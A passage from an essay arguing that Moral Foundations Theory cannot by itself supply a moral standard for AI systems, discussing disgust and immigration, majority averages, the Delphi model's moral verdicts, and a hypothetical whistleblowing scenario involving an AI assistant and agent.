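Graham and colleagues list immigration and "deviant sexuality" as current triggers for sanctity, which makes that premise hard to believe. Their account of disgust as a defence against disease may well explain why a man feels that his street has become dirtier since a foreign family moved in, but it doesn't show that the family has done anything wrong. If anything, it gives him a reason to distrust the feeling, because a mechanism for detecting infection is responding to people who aren't infectious. Someone can oppose immigration for reasons unrelated to disgust, and those reasons deserve an answer on their merits. But if a system weighs sanctity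 as people feel it, it would count the disgust itself against the family.

A designer could set the weight on sanctity to zero, but the system would then ignore the disgust people feel at the desecration of a grave, which many would want it to respect. To keep that reaction and discard others that also come from sanctity, the designer would need a standard other than sanctity.

Chen and colleagues rely on a standard of this kind. They give "let's donate a boat for them to go home", said about immigrants, as an example of a moral error, and class it as discrimination. They are right to object to it. But the theory could equally describe the speaker as acting on sanctity or loyalty, so the list of foundations alone can't make the remark an error. Their objection depends on a norm against discrimination, which they supplied themselves.

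Another approach is to take the average person as the standard. Kirgis hints at this by writing that most language models "overvalue" liberal foundations and "undervalue" conservative ones. His comparison with American adults is a useful measure of how far models are from the average, but that distance is a fault only if the average is right. Kirgis leaves that open and asks what moral foundations people should want language models to have.

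Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, argue that an average can't replace a system of ethics, because people form their ethics through debate and by dissenting from what others accept. If four out of five people at the factory think Nadia was wrong to report the fraud, a system that matched their average would side with the managers. Whistleblowers are often in the minority when they act, and a standard built on averages would count that against them.

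In *The Righteous Mind*, Haidt recommends that laws in diverse Western democracies aim, as a first approximation, at the greatest total good. He takes this standard from utilitarianism rather than from the foundations, which help him describe what people need in order to live well together.

### Describing a disagreement without taking a side

Defenders of the foundations can fairly reply that a system can use them to understand a moral disagreement without endorsing any side. Graham and colleagues had a similar aim, as they hoped the theory would give people a language for describing moralities other than their own. This use also avoids the doubtful premise, because a description of people's judgements can be accurate even if those judgements are wrong.

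If Nadia consulted an AI assistant the night before she sends the results, it could tell her that many of her team will probably feel betrayed, that her managers will see defiance, and that passengers would feel betrayed if she kept quiet. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a system should make genuine conflicts of value visible rather than hide them by repeating a user's opinion back to them. Even if Nadia is certain she is right, she is better off knowing how her team will react. Someone could also check the assistant's claims by asking the team. The five-field table would be much more useful to her than the labels alone, from which she would learn only that everyone is upset about betrayal.

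The reply works only if the system describes people's moral views rather than making moral judgements. Delphi is a model that learned to answer moral questions from crowdsourced judgements. Its developers defended it as a descriptive project in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) and distinguished "people think abandoning babies is bad" from "abandoning babies is bad", but Delphi's answers took the second form. Talat and colleagues note that it answered "you shouldn't" when asked about drinking coffee as a Mormon, and "It's bad" about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy. They argue that a model that gives moral judgements creates and reinforces norms, whatever its developers intended.

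This is a strong objection to Delphi but a weaker one to Nadia's assistant, which identifies whose view it is reporting. The assistant's developers still have to make moral choices, such as which groups to include and whether a neighbour's disgust at a foreign family should get as much space as the family's wish to live in peace. These choices are less drastic than a verdict, and the developers can explain them openly.

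The reply no longer works when a system has to act. Suppose an AI agent, rather than Nadia, finds the falsified tests while preparing the company's report to the regulator. It could describe how the managers, the engineers and the passengers would each see them, but it will still either include the real results in the report or leave them out. As Libert and colleagues point out, any way of handling a situation leads to some outcome, and that includes waiting for instructions. The agent needs a rule, such as never helping to conceal a danger to the public, and its designers will have to defend that rule with reasons that the five foundations don't supply.
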